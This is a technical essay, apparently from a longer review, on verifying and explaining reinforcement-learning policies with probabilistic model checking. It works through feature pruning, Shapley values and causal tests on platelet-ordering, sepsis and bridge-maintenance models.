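The models are also simplified. The bridge data are artificial, the platelet demand is based on a single region, and the sepsis records date from 2001 to 2012. The creators of the sepsis benchmark warn against drawing medical conclusions from it.

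In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) later applied the method to small policy networks whose weights two large language models had written directly, without training. In all 18 runs on three tasks, the first version reached the best possible probability. A further test required the policy to keep a fuel reserve until it had finished its task. In one run, the language model then corrected the network against a list of optimal actions. Agreement with the list rose to 98.4%, but the policy no longer met the fuel requirement. The correction had improved the policy state by state but made it worse over whole trajectories. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the policy met the requirement again.

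Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, studied a network that plans how to manufacture a part, one operation at a time. The network is a small language model rather than a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but each choice still affects the next. Trained on 15% of the data, it produced the correct plan for every part in the test set when it always picked its most probable next operation. The queries showed that it still gave more than 9% of its probability to other plans, which would sometimes appear if a factory sampled from the network. In versions trained on very little data, the most probable of these other plans put the operations in an impossible order, such as finishing a surface before shaping the part.

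Both papers support the case for queries about whole sequences, but Gross is an author of each. Independent researchers have mostly worked with recorded or simulated runs. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) describe a system that searches a library of video clips for those that match a temporal query. They tried it on a simulated car on a highway and on Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river, and noticed that the frog sometimes moved down, away from its goal, for no apparent reason.

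One of their example queries has the same form as the question about platelets. It retrieves clips in which the frog starts on the road with a car on its left, moves down at some point, and ends by drowning in the river. Watching these clips may suggest a cause to the user that a probability would not. To compare these drownings with safe crossings, the user would have to count the matching clips of each kind, and the library would have to be a fair sample of the agent's behavior.

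*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) extends this kind of questioning to teams. Its methods use simulated runs to answer when a group of agents performs a task, why it does not, and what it does next, and they give the answers as conditions in plain language. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) reverses the procedure. Its tool searches for a temporal formula that captures how policies differ, and uses PRISM to check the candidates.

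*SafetyDrift* (2026) models recorded runs of language-model agents as Markov chains and reports that the point after which a run can no longer avoid a violation depends on the type of task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no study in its collection that applied PRISM-style PCTL model checking to such agents' plans.

Results of this kind are rare partly because they take so much computation. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists tools for checking trained policies, and only three of the entries cover more than one step at a time. The others check, for instance, that a robot never drives forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. These checks need only the network, while a check over many steps also needs a model of the environment. Adding an automaton for a temporal formula can make that model exponentially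 larger, so the tools that could detect trouble building up over a whole run scale worst.

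## Why does a feature that changes the action not always change the outcome?

A manager whose policy runs short too often may want to know which input is causing the problem. The network might make too little use of the weekday and so order too little on Fridays, or it might respond poorly to old stock. The manager could compute feature importance scores, but most of them measure how strongly an input affects the policy's action rather than how it affects shortages.

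A feature can change an agent's action without changing the outcome when the alternative actions are equally good. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) gives the example of an agent looking for the shortest route through a city. At a junction where left and right are equally good, it turns left if it observes a certain road sign and right otherwise. The sign determines which way the agent turns but contributes nothing to its performance.

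### Three ways to score a feature

Gross's three case studies use different scores. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the states, keeps the other features fixed, and counts how often the policy's action changes. If the network orders 14 units in a Friday state, the test might replace "Friday" with "Tuesday" and run the network again. The count ignores the size of the change, so a drop from 14 units to 13 counts as much as a drop from 14 to none.

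Gradient saliency is the slope of the network's output with respect to one input:

|∂π(o)/∂fᵢ|

A network's output has a steep slope with respect to an input when a small change in that input moves the output a lot. But a network that chooses among 64 actions scores each one and takes the highest, so the scores can move without changing the choice. The slope also depends on the input's units. For the same network, the slope for a fluid dose is a thousand times steeper per liter than per milliliter.

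Pruning sets all the weights leading out of one input to zero, which has the same effect as feeding the network a constant 0 for that feature. COOL-MC then rebuilds the induced Markov chain and runs the query again. Pruning therefore measures a change in the outcome, while the other two scores measure a change in the action or in the numbers used to choose it.

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, introduced this combination of pruning and model checking and tested it in five small environments. Removing the input x, a position coordinate, from an obstacle-avoidance policy reduced its chance of going 100 steps without a collision from 0.68 to 0.25. A taxi policy still completed two jobs with certainty after losing one coordinate of the passenger's location. A trading policy never went bankrupt, with or without the selling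 price, but removing the price could still have a large effect on profit, which would need a separate query.

### From changed actions to changed outcomes

In 2002, Kakade and Langford published an identity that connects the two kinds of change. Let π be the original policy and π′ an altered one, for example the same network with one feature hidden. V(s) and Q(s, a) are the original policy's value function and Q-function. With a time limit and no discounting,

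V′(s₀) − V(s₀) = E′[ Σ ( Q(sₜ, π′(sₜ)) − V(sₜ) ) ]

where V′ is the altered policy's expected return and E′ averages over the altered policy's trajectories. (V and Q also depend on the time left, which the notation omits.)

To see why this holds, suppose the altered policy acts for t steps and the original policy acts from then on. The expected return is V(s₀) if the switch comes at the start and V′(s₀) if it comes at the end. Delaying the switch by one step changes only which policy acts at that step, and the term for that step in the sum is the resulting change in expected return. Adding these changes over all the steps gives V′(s₀) − V(s₀).

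The difference Q − V is known as the advantage. It is zero wherever both policies choose the same action. If the reward is 1 for the first shortage and 0 for everything else, V is the risk of a shortage, and the advantage is the risk added by one changed order. The identity then becomes a product:

change in risk = average number of changed orders per run × average added risk per changed order

Both averages are over runs of the altered policy, so they depend on how often that policy visits the states where its orders differ.

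The busy shop with two stock levels shows how much this matters. The shop orders 1 unit when stock is 3 and 3 units when stock is 1. Suppose a fault fixes the stock reading at 3, so the shop orders 1 unit every day. The risk of a shortage within five days rises from 27.3% to 47.2%. Only the orders at stock 1 have changed:

| Day | Chance of starting with 1 unit and no shortage so far | Added risk from ordering 1 instead of 3 | Product |
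|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.147 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0.420 | 0.147 | 0.062 |
| 4 | 0.441 | 0.210 | 0.093 |
| 5 | 0.412 | 0 | 0 |

On day 4, for example, the smaller order leaves 1 unit instead of 3 at the start of day 5, which brings a 30% chance of a shortage. This adds to the risk only if day 4 passes without a shortage, which has probability 0.7, so the added risk is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The order on day 5 arrives too late to matter. Apart from rounding, the products add up to the whole rise of 19.8 percentage points.

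An analyst who used the working shop's visits would predict a rise of only 11.9 points. The working shop always returns to 3 units after a day at 1, but the faulty shop never does, so it keeps making the same mistake.

Suppose that hiding one feature changes 40% of a policy's orders, and each change adds 0.0001 to the risk of a shortage. Hiding another feature changes only 1% of the orders, but each change adds 0.02. Averaged over all orders, hiding the first feature adds 0.4 × 0.0001 = 0.00004 to the risk, and hiding the second adds 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. The first feature has a fifth as much effect on the risk, but its score would be forty times higher if we only counted changed actions.

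Effects can also cancel out. If hiding the weekday made Friday's orders riskier and Tuesday's safer, the overall risk might barely change even though both effects were large. A manager worried about Fridays would have to repeat the query with the weekday hidden only on Fridays.

### Labels for the most important feature

COOL-MC can use importance scores to label each state in the chain with the feature whose shuffling most often changes the action. For example, the label imp_d marks states where that feature is the day of the week. Queries can use these labels like any others. Gross credits the approach to Gross and Spieker (2025), in *PCTL Model Checking for Temporal RL Policy Safety Explanations*.

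One of the queries proposed for platelets is

P=?[F (friday ∧ ¬imp_d)]

Gross suggests the formula as a way to detect whether the policy ignores the weekday when placing the critical order before the weekend. But the label marks only the top feature. If the weekday is a close second to fresh stock on some Friday, the formula still holds, even though the network may be using the weekday heavily. To detect whether the policy ignores the weekday, the analyst would need a label for states where changing the weekday doesn't change the order.

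The platelet study reports the expected number of steps until each feature first ranks on top. Stock that expires the same night already ranks first in the initial state. The weekday first ranks on top after about 3 steps, pending orders after 9.5, the freshest stock after 10.7 and stock with three days left after 20.9. Gross describes these figures as the time until a feature's most important value appears, but the labels record ranks, not values. The figures also don't show how often a feature ranks first afterwards.

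These ranks have little to do with the risk of an empty shelf. Stock that expires the same night ranks first at the start, yet pruning it slightly lowers the probability of "empty". The freshest stock takes more than five days on average to reach the top rank, yet pruning it raises that probability the most.

In the sepsis study, the total amount of fluid the patient received in the previous four hours ranks as the top feature in 93.4% of the states, or about 670 of 717. Gross also reports a probability of 1.0 that a patient reaches such a state. This adds almost nothing, because a patient could hardly avoid them when nearly every state is one. A more useful figure would be the share of patients for whom this feature ranks first at every step, reported separately for those who survive and those who die.

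### Optimal treatment from one dominant feature

Gross suspects that the sepsis network has learned simply to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. Consistent with this, pruning the previous dose lowers survival more than pruning any other input. Yet with all its inputs, the network reaches the highest survival probability possible in the model.

If the identity is applied with an optimal policy as the original and the network as the altered policy, every advantage is zero or negative, because no action can beat the optimal one. So if the total is zero, the advantage must be zero in every state the network can reach. To the four decimal places reported, the network therefore picks an optimal treatment in all of those states, and its dependence on the previous dose does no harm in this model.

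A network can probably do this because each of the 716 clinical states has a single fixed list of 47 measurements. A finely measured quantity such as a fluid dose may differ between almost any two states, and the network could then use it to tell them apart. Units may also contribute. Fluid in milliliters can run to hundreds or thousands, while blood acidity varies by a few tenths, so shuffling the fluid dose could change the network's inputs much more than shuffling acidity would, unless the training program rescaled them.

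Gross is mainly concerned about patients outside the model, for whom the previous dose and the patient's condition may not be related in the same way. That concern is reasonable for a treatment policy, but neither an importance score nor the optimal survival figure can show whether it is justified. Testing it would require building a second model, perhaps from another hospital's records, in which the relationship is different, and computing the same network's survival probability there.

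### Fresh stock and pending orders

The largest pruning effects come from the platelet study. Pruning the number of units with five days left raises the probability of reaching "empty" within 100 days by 1,048%, from 2.9% to about 33%. Pruning the number with four days left raises it by 883%, to about 29%. Gross concludes that the policy relies heavily on information about fresh stock to prevent shortages.

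The direction of the effect is strange. Pruning gives the network a 0 for fresh stock, which normally means that there are no fresh units. A sensible ordering rule would then order more, making empty shelves rarer. In the printed model, a morning can be "empty" only if no order was placed the day before. So the pruned policy must be skipping orders much more often, even though the network's inputs suggest that stock is low.

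One possible explanation is that the network orders too much. Suppose the bank has 18 units on a Friday, 12 of them fresh. The pruned network's input includes only the other 6, and it selects an order of 16. That would bring the total to 34, above the limit of 30. If the simulator replaces a forbidden order with the first permitted one, as it does in the bridge study, the bank orders nothing. The 18 units then have to last through Monday, and average demand over those four days is also 18.

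In that case, much of the rise to 33% would come from a rule about oversized orders. This is an inference, but it is easy to check by counting how often the pruned network orders more than the limit allows. The other query gives it some support, because pruning the stock with four days left also raises the probability of "full" by 22%, so the bank reaches both extremes more often.

Pruning the weekday or either of the two oldest stock classes lowers the probability of "empty" by up to 30%. Gross attributes this to minor noise in the network's decisions. For old stock, a trade-off between empty and full shelves seems at least as likely. Pruning the stock that expires the same night raises the probability of "full" by 37%, from 1.05% to about 1.4%. When its input omits old units, the policy may order more, which makes an empty shelf less likely and a full one more likely.

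The comparison between old and fresh stock is also uneven, because the bank hands out its oldest units first and so probably has few of them left on most mornings. Pruning an input cannot change the order in a state where that input was already 0.

Pruning the pending-orders input has no effect on either probability. Gross suggests that the policy has learned to get enough information from the stock on the shelf. But the network may never have had anything to learn from this input. An order is pending only until the end of that day's demand phase, before the policy places its next order. If the program then resets the pending amount to 0, the network receives a 0 every time it orders, and pruning changes nothing. Otherwise, the input repeats the number of units that have just arrived. An effect of exactly zero fits the reset better, though the printed description doesn't mention a reset.

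Pending orders still rank as the top feature in some states that the policy reaches, because shuffling the pending amount can change the network's output without changing the stock. The chain includes demand phases, when an order is on its way. The shuffle may change the output there, but the only permitted action is to let demand occur. The shuffle can also put a large pending amount into an ordering state, where it would never appear in normal use.

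### Which bridge is at risk?

Gross averaged the bridge policy's gradient saliency over 22,394 reachable states. The year scored 2.53 and the position in the budget cycle 2.41. Bridge 1's condition scored 2.09, compared with 1.28 for bridge 2 and 0.88 for bridge 3.

Gross then looked at states in which one bridge was at level 3 or below and the other two were at level 5 or above. Bridge 1's condition ranked first when bridge 1 was the worst, and it still ranked first when bridge 2 was the worst, with 1.43 against 1.11 for bridge 2's condition. When bridge 3 was the worst, the two measures of time ranked highest and bridge 3's condition ranked sixth. Gross concludes that the policy is biased towards bridge 1 and may not maintain bridge 3 well enough.

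If so, bridge 3 should fail more often than its rate of decay alone would explain. The study cannot show this, because its label "failed" applies when any of the three bridges reaches level 0. Three further queries would separate them:

P=?[F cond_b1 = 0], P=?[F cond_b2 = 0], P=?[F cond_b3 = 0]

Each run ends at the first failure, so the three probabilities should add up to the overall 3.55%, or slightly more if two bridges can fail in the same year.

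Low saliency could even reflect generous maintenance. The network most often selects minor maintenance for bridges 1 and 2 and major maintenance for bridge 3. A policy that repairs one bridge thoroughly by default has less need to adjust to that bridge's condition, at least while the budget lasts.

The saliency averages also weight rarely visited states the same as common ones. Weighting each state by the chance of visiting it would bring them closer to what the identity requires.

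One test in the study does connect a feature to an outcome. Gross replaced the exact rating of bridge 1, the bridge with the highest saliency, with one of three values (2, 5 or 7) and ran the failure query again. The failure probability fell only from 3.547% to 3.542%, so the network does not need the exact rating. It may still need a rough one, since the test moved the rating by at most two levels.

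By contrast, replacing the true year with a year from the last budget cycle doubled the probability of failure. That test changed the year by up to 16 years, so the result does not show that the year matters more than bridge 1's condition. A fair comparison would hide each feature completely and in the same way.

### Why zero does not mean "unknown"

Hiding a feature from a network is difficult because the network requires a number for every input. Pruning supplies a 0, and in most of these models 0 has a meaning. In the platelet model, a weekday of 0 means Monday, so the pruned network places every order as if it were Monday. In the sepsis model, a previous dose of 0 means that the patient received no fluids, and in the bridge model, a condition of 0 means that the bridge has collapsed.

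Removing the stock reading from the shop's policy can make the reading look vital for safety or make the shop look safer without it, depending on the value that replaces it. The policy orders enough to bring the total to 4, so the order is 4 minus the stock reading. When the reading was stuck at 3, the shop ordered 1 unit a day and the five-day risk rose to 47.2%. Pruning fixes the reading at 0, so the shop orders 4 units a day. Every morning after the first then begins with at least 4 units, and the shop never runs short, although its stock grows by an average of 2.4 units a day.

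Shuffling a feature's values avoids replacing it with a fixed value, but it can produce impossible states. If one platelet state has 20 fresh units and another has 15 units with four days left, a shuffle could combine them into a stock of 35, above the limit of 30. Beechey and colleagues describe this as a general problem with methods that treat features as independent, including SHAP, a software package that earlier studies applied to reinforcement learning.

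The alternative is to average over states that could really occur. If s_C stands for the features that remain known, the policy without the others is

π_C(a|s) = Σ p(s′|s_C) · π(a|s′)

where the sum runs over states s′ with the same known features, each weighted by how often the policy visits it. To hide the freshest stock on a Tuesday with two old units, for example, one would look at all such Tuesdays and use the mix of orders that the policy places on them. Usually an analyst has to estimate these weights from samples, but the induced Markov chain makes it possible to compute them.

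Hiding the feature produces a randomized policy, because the feature might have had several values. This shows how much the existing network depends on the feature. To find out whether the task itself requires the feature, one could train a new network without it. That network might learn to use other inputs instead.

### Scoring features by performance

Once there is a reasonable way to hide features, one can score them by their effect on the outcome. Beechey and colleagues show that applying Shapley values to the value function fails in both directions, even though that function predicts the return.

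One of their examples is a small grid where the best move is always north. The expected return is 8 from the two lower squares and 9 from the two upper ones. On a lower square, knowing the vertical position lowers the predicted return from an average of 8.5 to 8, so that feature gets a score of −0.5. But the agent would have gone north and earned 8 even without knowing its position, so the feature changed the prediction without affecting performance.

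In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an agent that plays perfectly always draws, so its value is 0 in every position. Every square therefore gets a score of 0, even the two that show the opponent is about to complete a line and the agent must block. If the agent could not observe those two squares, it might well lose. The value function doesn't reflect this because it is calculated for an agent that observes the whole board whenever it acts.

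They solve this by letting the policy act without the hidden features and measuring the return it gets. In the grid, every feature correctly scores 0.

The same idea corrects a result from the two shops. The stock reading scored higher in the quiet shop than in the far riskier busy one when it was scored by its effect on the order. Now suppose the shop can't read its stock on the second morning of the five days, when it has 1 unit. In the busy shop, averaging over the states it usually visits gives a 77% chance of ordering 1 unit and a 23% chance of ordering 3. The smaller order raises the risk by 14.7 percentage points, so losing the reading raises it by 0.77 × 14.7, or 11.3 points. The same calculation gives 2.7 points in the quiet shop, so the reading now scores higher in the busy shop, where a mistake is more dangerous.

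When a policy uses several features, Shapley values have an advantage over removing one feature at a time. Suppose two features carry the same information, and the risk of shortage is 3% if the policy has at least one of them and 30% if it has neither. Removing either one alone leaves the risk at 3%, so both look useless. Shapley values also include the cases in which the other feature is hidden, so each feature gets half of the 27-point reduction.

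This approach requires many calculations. Eight platelet features have 256 subsets, and each would need its own chain and query, which seems feasible for a chain of a few thousand states. The 47 sepsis features have about 140 trillion subsets. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops faster approximations for such cases. It trains a model that produces the scores for any state directly, without repeating the calculation, and that can learn from data a different policy collected.

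No published study seems to have scored the platelet policy's features in this way, with the risk of a shortage as the outcome.

### When the effect arrives

A performance score covers the whole run and does not show when the damage occurs. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) accounts for time, but it works backward from the policy's current action. It measures how much each feature of the current state caused that action, then does the same for earlier states and actions.

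In the shop, yesterday's order can be a strong cause of today's. If the shop began yesterday with 1 unit, today's stock equals yesterday's order. If it ordered 3 units yesterday, it orders 1 today, and if it had ordered 1, it would order 3. This holds whatever the demand was, so the connection is equally strong in the busy shop and the quiet one. To learn about risk, the manager would need to work back from the shortage.

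Another approach is to look forward and split the expected outcome by day. Suppose the busy shop begins today with 1 unit. The table compares the policy's usual order of 3 with an order of 1, assuming that the shop follows its policy from tomorrow on:

| Chance of a shortage | Order 3 today | Order 1 today |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Tomorrow | 0 | 0.30 |
| In two days | 0.09 | 0 |
| In three days | 0.063 | 0.09 |

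The columns add up to 0.45 expected shortages over the four days with the usual order and 0.69 with the smaller one. The rows show that nearly all the harm comes tomorrow and that the smaller order is safer the day after, because the shop will have restocked by then. If hiding the stock reading reduces the order from 3 to 1, the table also shows when hiding it raises the risk of a shortage.

If the model is known, these figures take one short calculation per day. Without a model, a learning method can estimate them from experience, including for actions the policy would not normally choose. They are still averages, so only a query about whole trajectories would show whether shortages tomorrow and in three days tend to occur in the same runs.

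## When is an action before a failure a cause of it?

In the Thursday model, the policy places a small order on 67% of the trajectories that end in shortage and on 81% of the others. Those figures don't reveal what would happen if the bank ordered more. Suppose that when stock is normal, a large order would lower the later risk of shortage from 5% to 1%. Thursdays with low stock stay as they are, because the policy already places a large order then. The overall risk becomes

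0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.028

Replacing every small order with a large one would therefore cut shortages by more than half, from 6% to 2.8%, even though small orders are less common before shortages than in other weeks.

The stock level is a confounder because it affects both the order and the risk. Normal stock leads to a small order and also protects the bank, so comparing weeks with small orders to weeks with large ones mostly compares normal stock with low stock. At the same stock level, the small order is five times as risky as the large one.

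Comparing cases with the same value of the confounder, the usual remedy, doesn't work inside the induced Markov chain, because the policy always places the small order when stock is normal. The chain contains no Thursday with normal stock and a large order, so no query on it can return the 1%. The analyst has to go back to the decision process, which also has transition probabilities for orders that the policy never places. *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi and Paoletti, 2022) makes the same distinction in general terms, between conditioning on a value, which leaves spurious associations in place, and forcing the value (an intervention), which removes the influence of its usual causes.

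Researchers have proposed several tests for whether an action caused an outcome, and they disagree about the small order:

| Test | Comparison | Result for the small order | A cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability raising | Risk after the order, and overall risk | 5% against 6% | No |
| Action replacement | Overall risk with the order, and with a substitute | 6% against 2.8% | Yes |
| Counterfactual on one run | What happened, and what would have happened with the same luck | A large order prevents at least 80% of these shortages | Usually |
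| History score | Risk after the order, and average risk after the alternatives | 5% against 1% | Yes |

### Raising the probability

An old idea in philosophy is that a cause comes before its effect and makes it more likely. Baier, Piribauer and Ziemek (2022), in *Foundations of probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes*, turn this into a definition that a model checker can use. A set of states C is a cause of a set of final states E if

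Pr(F E | F C) > Pr(F E)

In a decision process, the inequality must hold under every policy that can reach C, but fixing the policy leaves only one chain to check.

The state in which the policy places the small order fails the test, since 5% is below 6%. Low stock passes, with 10%. It is a good predictor, which is useful to a manager who wants an early warning. But it precedes only a third of the shortages (0.02/0.06), and the manager can't do much about it on the day, since the policy already places its large order then.

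A label that groups many states can count as a cause even if some of those states make the effect less likely. In one example from Baier and colleagues, a process visits each of two states with probability 1/3. The effect has probability 1/2 overall, but it is certain from the first state and has probability only 1/4 from the second. Averaged over the two states, its probability is 5/8, so together they count as a "global" cause. In the same way, the label "under-order" could count as a cause even if many of the under-orders were harmless. A "strict" version of the definition checks each state separately.

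If an effect has probability 1, no earlier event can raise that probability, so none passes the test for being a cause. An eventual shortage is usually certain for a bank that keeps operating, so the analyst has to set a time limit before looking for the shortage's causes.

The definition applies to states, but Baier and colleagues also describe a way to test an action. The analyst makes two copies of the model, one that allows only that action in the state in question and one that allows every other action there. A fair coin flip determines which copy runs. For a Thursday with normal stock, the risk is 5% in the copy with the small order and 1% in the copy with the large one. The small order now passes because its risk is above the 3% average. Stock is normal in both copies, so the stock level can no longer distort the comparison.

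This version does not work if the process can return to the state. Adding the date to the state solves this, and the test then concerns one order on one date. Another problem is that the inequality must hold for every policy, and a policy may behave differently in the two copies. The small order would pass only if the best possible decisions after it were still riskier than the worst possible decisions after a large one. Few orders would meet that standard, so the analyst should assume that the trained policy makes all later decisions.

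### Replacing the action

Action replacement produced the 2.8% figure. The program replaces one action with another wherever the policy would take the first, rebuilds the induced Markov chain and runs the query again. The result is the risk the bank would face under the altered policy.

That answer depends on the substitute and on how the rest of the policy responds, as the busy shop with two stock levels shows. The shop orders enough to bring stock plus order up to 4 units. Suppose someone replaces every order of 1 unit with an order of 3. The five-day risk falls from 27.3% to 14.5%, but not to zero, because after a quiet day the shop opens with 5 units and orders nothing. If demand is high that day, the shop opens with only 2 units the next morning and can run short again. With a target of 6, the shop would also order 1 unit when it had 5, and the risk would be zero.

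Later orders can therefore undo part of a swap. The small order at stock 3 is still a cause of shortages in the shop, but the size of its effect depends on the whole policy, not just on that order.

### Platelet orders of 14 units

Gross applied action replacement to the platelet policy, changing every order of 14 units to 6. The policy orders 14 units in 11.8% of its reachable states. The change lowered the probability of "empty" (a morning with nothing on the shelf) within 100 days from 0.029 to 0.0287, and the probability of "full" from 0.0105 to 0.0103. Gross concludes that the policy places these orders when it has enough stock to absorb a smaller delivery.

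The baseline of 0.029 is rounded and could be anything from 0.0285 to 0.0295, so the probability of "empty" may even have risen slightly. Either way, it changed by less than 3% of its value.

It is less clear that stock was ample. Stock and order together cannot exceed 30 units, so the bank can have at most 16 units when it actually places an order of 14. On a Friday, 16 units is less than average demand through Monday. A policy that restocks to a fixed level also places its larger orders when stock is low. With a target of 20, an order of 14 means that only 6 units are left. Gross doesn't report how much stock the bank had in these states, but a query could help:

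P=?[F≤200 (pr_14 ∧ stock ≤ 6)]

This is the probability that the policy orders 14 units at least once in 100 days with 6 or fewer on the shelf. If it is high, the explanation based on ample stock is probably wrong.

The encoding may also explain the small change. An "empty" morning can only follow a day without an order, so it cannot come directly after an order of either 14 or 6. The eight missing units can affect this label only after a later day without an order, and on most weekdays the policy can order them the next morning, when its input includes the lower stock.

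Patients may still go without in the meantime. Suppose the bank orders on Tuesday and uses up all its stock by that night. Demand on Wednesday averages 8 units. The chance of a shortage that day is 1.7% if 14 units arrive and 69% if 6 arrive. But the query doesn't count a shortage in either case if the policy orders anything on Wednesday. The swap could therefore have caused many shortages without changing the published figure.

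Fridays are different because the policy cannot order again until Monday. If the shelf is bare on Friday night, weekend demand has a 0.07% chance of using up a delivery of 14 units by Monday morning, but a 38% chance of using up a delivery of 6. If the policy often ordered 14 units on Fridays when stock was low, the swap should have sharply raised the probability of "empty". The published result suggests that such Fridays are rare. The policy may have ample stock on Fridays, or it may usually order some other amount.

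The swap might also have increased some deliveries. If the platelet simulator cancels orders above the stock limit, an order of 6 would sometimes be delivered where an order of 14 had not been.

The result for "full" is also weak evidence about waste, because units can expire on half-empty shelves. To find out what the swap does, the analyst would have to repeat it with a label for shortage and a count of expired units.

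### Bridge repairs

In the bridge study, Gross replaced every minor repair with a major one, which costs twice as much. This changed 37 of the 63 combinations of repairs that the full budget can cover. The probability that the budget ever reaches zero rose nearly nineteenfold, from 1.17 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.20 × 10⁻⁵, which is still only about 1 in 45,000. Gross takes the increase as a measure of how much the policy's cautious spending depends on cheap repairs.

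An empty budget may not measure this well. The swap turns the combination the network chooses most often into three major repairs, which cost 6 units instead of 4, so a four-year budget of 10 covers it only once. If the network kept choosing it and the simulator kept substituting "do nothing", each cycle would have one round of major repairs instead of two rounds of mostly minor ones, and 4 units would be left unspent.

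So the swap could make the bridges safer or less safe. Gross doesn't report the probability of failure after the swap, although the same altered chain could have provided it.

Gross does report the failure probability for another swap. It stayed at 3.55% when major repair was substituted for full replacement of a bridge, and Gross concludes that this policy can do without full replacement and be just as safe. That is correct for the altered policy in this model. But if the network almost never selected full replacement, or the budget rarely allowed it, the failure probability would stay the same however valuable replacement was. The analyst should first check how often the simulator carries out full replacement under the original policy.

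### From all states to one

A swap in all states gives a single total for many different situations. Suppose half of the normal Thursdays begin with fresh stock and half with old stock. With fresh stock, the risk of shortage is 1% after either order. With old stock, it is 9% after the small order and 1% after the large one. The averages are 5% and 1%, as before, and replacing all the small orders still lowers the overall risk by 3.2 percentage points. But the whole improvement comes from Thursdays with old stock. With fresh stock, the larger order would only add waste.

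A total near zero is just as hard to interpret, because effects in different states can cancel. In the platelet model, a smaller order can make "empty" less likely, because after a large delivery the policy may order nothing the next day, which makes an "empty" morning possible. Ordering 6 units instead of 14 could therefore raise the risk on a few Fridays and lower it on other days, which would be consistent with the published total.

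To learn about one state, the analyst can change the order there once and leave everything else to the policy. If V(s) is the risk of shortage from state s, the change in risk from ordering a′ instead is

Σ Tr(s, a′, s′) · V(s′) − V(s)

where the sum runs over the states s′ that can follow. This is the advantage from the identity of Kakade and Langford, with shortage as the outcome. The substitute order may lead to states outside the policy's chain, in which case the program has to extend the chain before it can compute V there. With a time limit, V also depends on how many days are left.

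In the shop, ordering 3 units instead of 1 on just the first morning lowers the five-day risk from 27.3% to 21.6%. Making the same change whenever the rule is to order 1 unit lowers it to 14.5%. A manager reviewing yesterday's order needs the first number, which measures the effect of changing a single decision, but a manager about to change the software needs the second.

### What would have happened on this run?

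Suppose the bank ran short last week after a small order on a Thursday with normal stock. The manager wants to know whether a large order would have prevented that shortage. Average risks are not enough, because the manager already knows the week went badly. The comparison should keep last week's bad luck and change only the order.

In the shop, one can replay the same demand with a different order. Suppose the shop opens with 3 units, orders 1, and has high demand on two days in a row. It begins the second day with 1 unit and runs short by 2. If it had ordered 3 units on the first day, it would have begun the second with 3 and served everyone. A different order on the second day would have arrived too late. The first order is therefore one cause of the shortage, though low demand on either day would also have prevented it.

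To do this in general, one needs a structural causal model. Such a model treats each new state as a fixed function of the old state, the action and a random factor u:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, uₜ)

The analyst infers the random factors from the observed run, changes the policy, and recomputes the run with the same factors. *Causal temporal reasoning for Markov decision processes* (Kazemi, Lally and Paoletti, 2025), the later version of Kazemi and Paoletti's paper, illustrates this with a robot moving in two dimensions. The robot makes three moves, each the sum of its chosen action and an unknown disturbance, and ends at (1.3, 2.1), inside an unsafe region that begins at (1, 2). Subtracting the chosen actions from the observed moves gives the disturbances. If two of the actions are changed and the disturbances stay the same, the robot ends at (0.9, 1.4), outside the region.

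The logic in both papers, PCFTL (probabilistic counterfactual temporal logic), extends PCTL* with a formula for such questions:

I@t . P=?[φ]

This is the probability of φ if the change, I, had begun t steps before the end of the observed run. If t is 0, the change starts at the end of the run. If t is 0 and nothing is changed, the formula is the ordinary P of PCTL. φ can also cover events after the observed run ends. There is no observed randomness to hold fixed for that period, so the model draws new random factors. Kazemi and Paoletti point out that this can matter for safety. Two policies may both avoid an obstacle during the observed run but leave a robot in positions with different risks later.

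A decision process does not always determine whether an action caused a later failure. On Thursdays with normal stock, the small order leads to a shortage in 5% of cases and the large order in 1%. The 1% may be the worst weeks among the 5%, when demand is too high for either order. In that case, a large order would have prevented 80% of the shortages that followed small ones. But the large order may fail in different weeks, and then it would have prevented all of them. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which figure is right.

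Kazemi and colleagues deal with this by using a kind of structural model that Oberst and Sontag proposed in 2019. It has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that the outcome stays the same unless the change makes some other outcome relatively more likely. A larger order makes "no shortage" more likely, so under this assumption it can never turn a good week into a bad one. The answer is then exactly 80%. The assumption is sensible for stock, because extra units don't create extra demand. It is harder to justify when nobody knows where the randomness comes from. With another common kind of structural model, the answer can depend on the order in which one lists the states.

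A blood bank may not need the assumption. Demand is the only source of chance in the platelet model, so a bank that records each day's demand can replay it with different orders. Recording only the states is not enough, because they don't show how much demand went unmet.

In a test on a four-by-four grid, Kazemi and Paoletti recorded runs of a deliberately unsafe policy and asked what an optimal policy would have done with the same luck. The optimal policy reached the goal safely more often, and it did better when it took over at the start than when it took over one step later. These results are estimates from repeated sampling, whereas Storm's answers are exact.

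In *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics*, Finkbeiner and Siber (2023) build on the philosopher David Lewis's theory that the truth of a what-if claim depends on the alternative worlds most similar to the actual one. Their logic combines such claims with temporal operators, and they outline a procedure for checking the resulting formulas on a recorded sequence, which could be a run of a trained policy.

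### Which step mattered most?

Replaying a run is practical when the manager already suspects a particular order, but in a long run someone first has to find the orders worth checking. EDGE, a method from 2021, looks for the steps that matter most to the final reward by learning a model that predicts the reward from the whole run. In runs of the Thursday model, small orders go with fewer shortages, and a predictor trained on those runs would probably learn this. It could then score the small order as protective, for the same reason that the order fails the probability-raising test.

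StateMask, which followed in 2023, uses interventions instead. It learns the steps at which random actions can replace the agent's own without changing the final reward, and treats the remaining steps as important.

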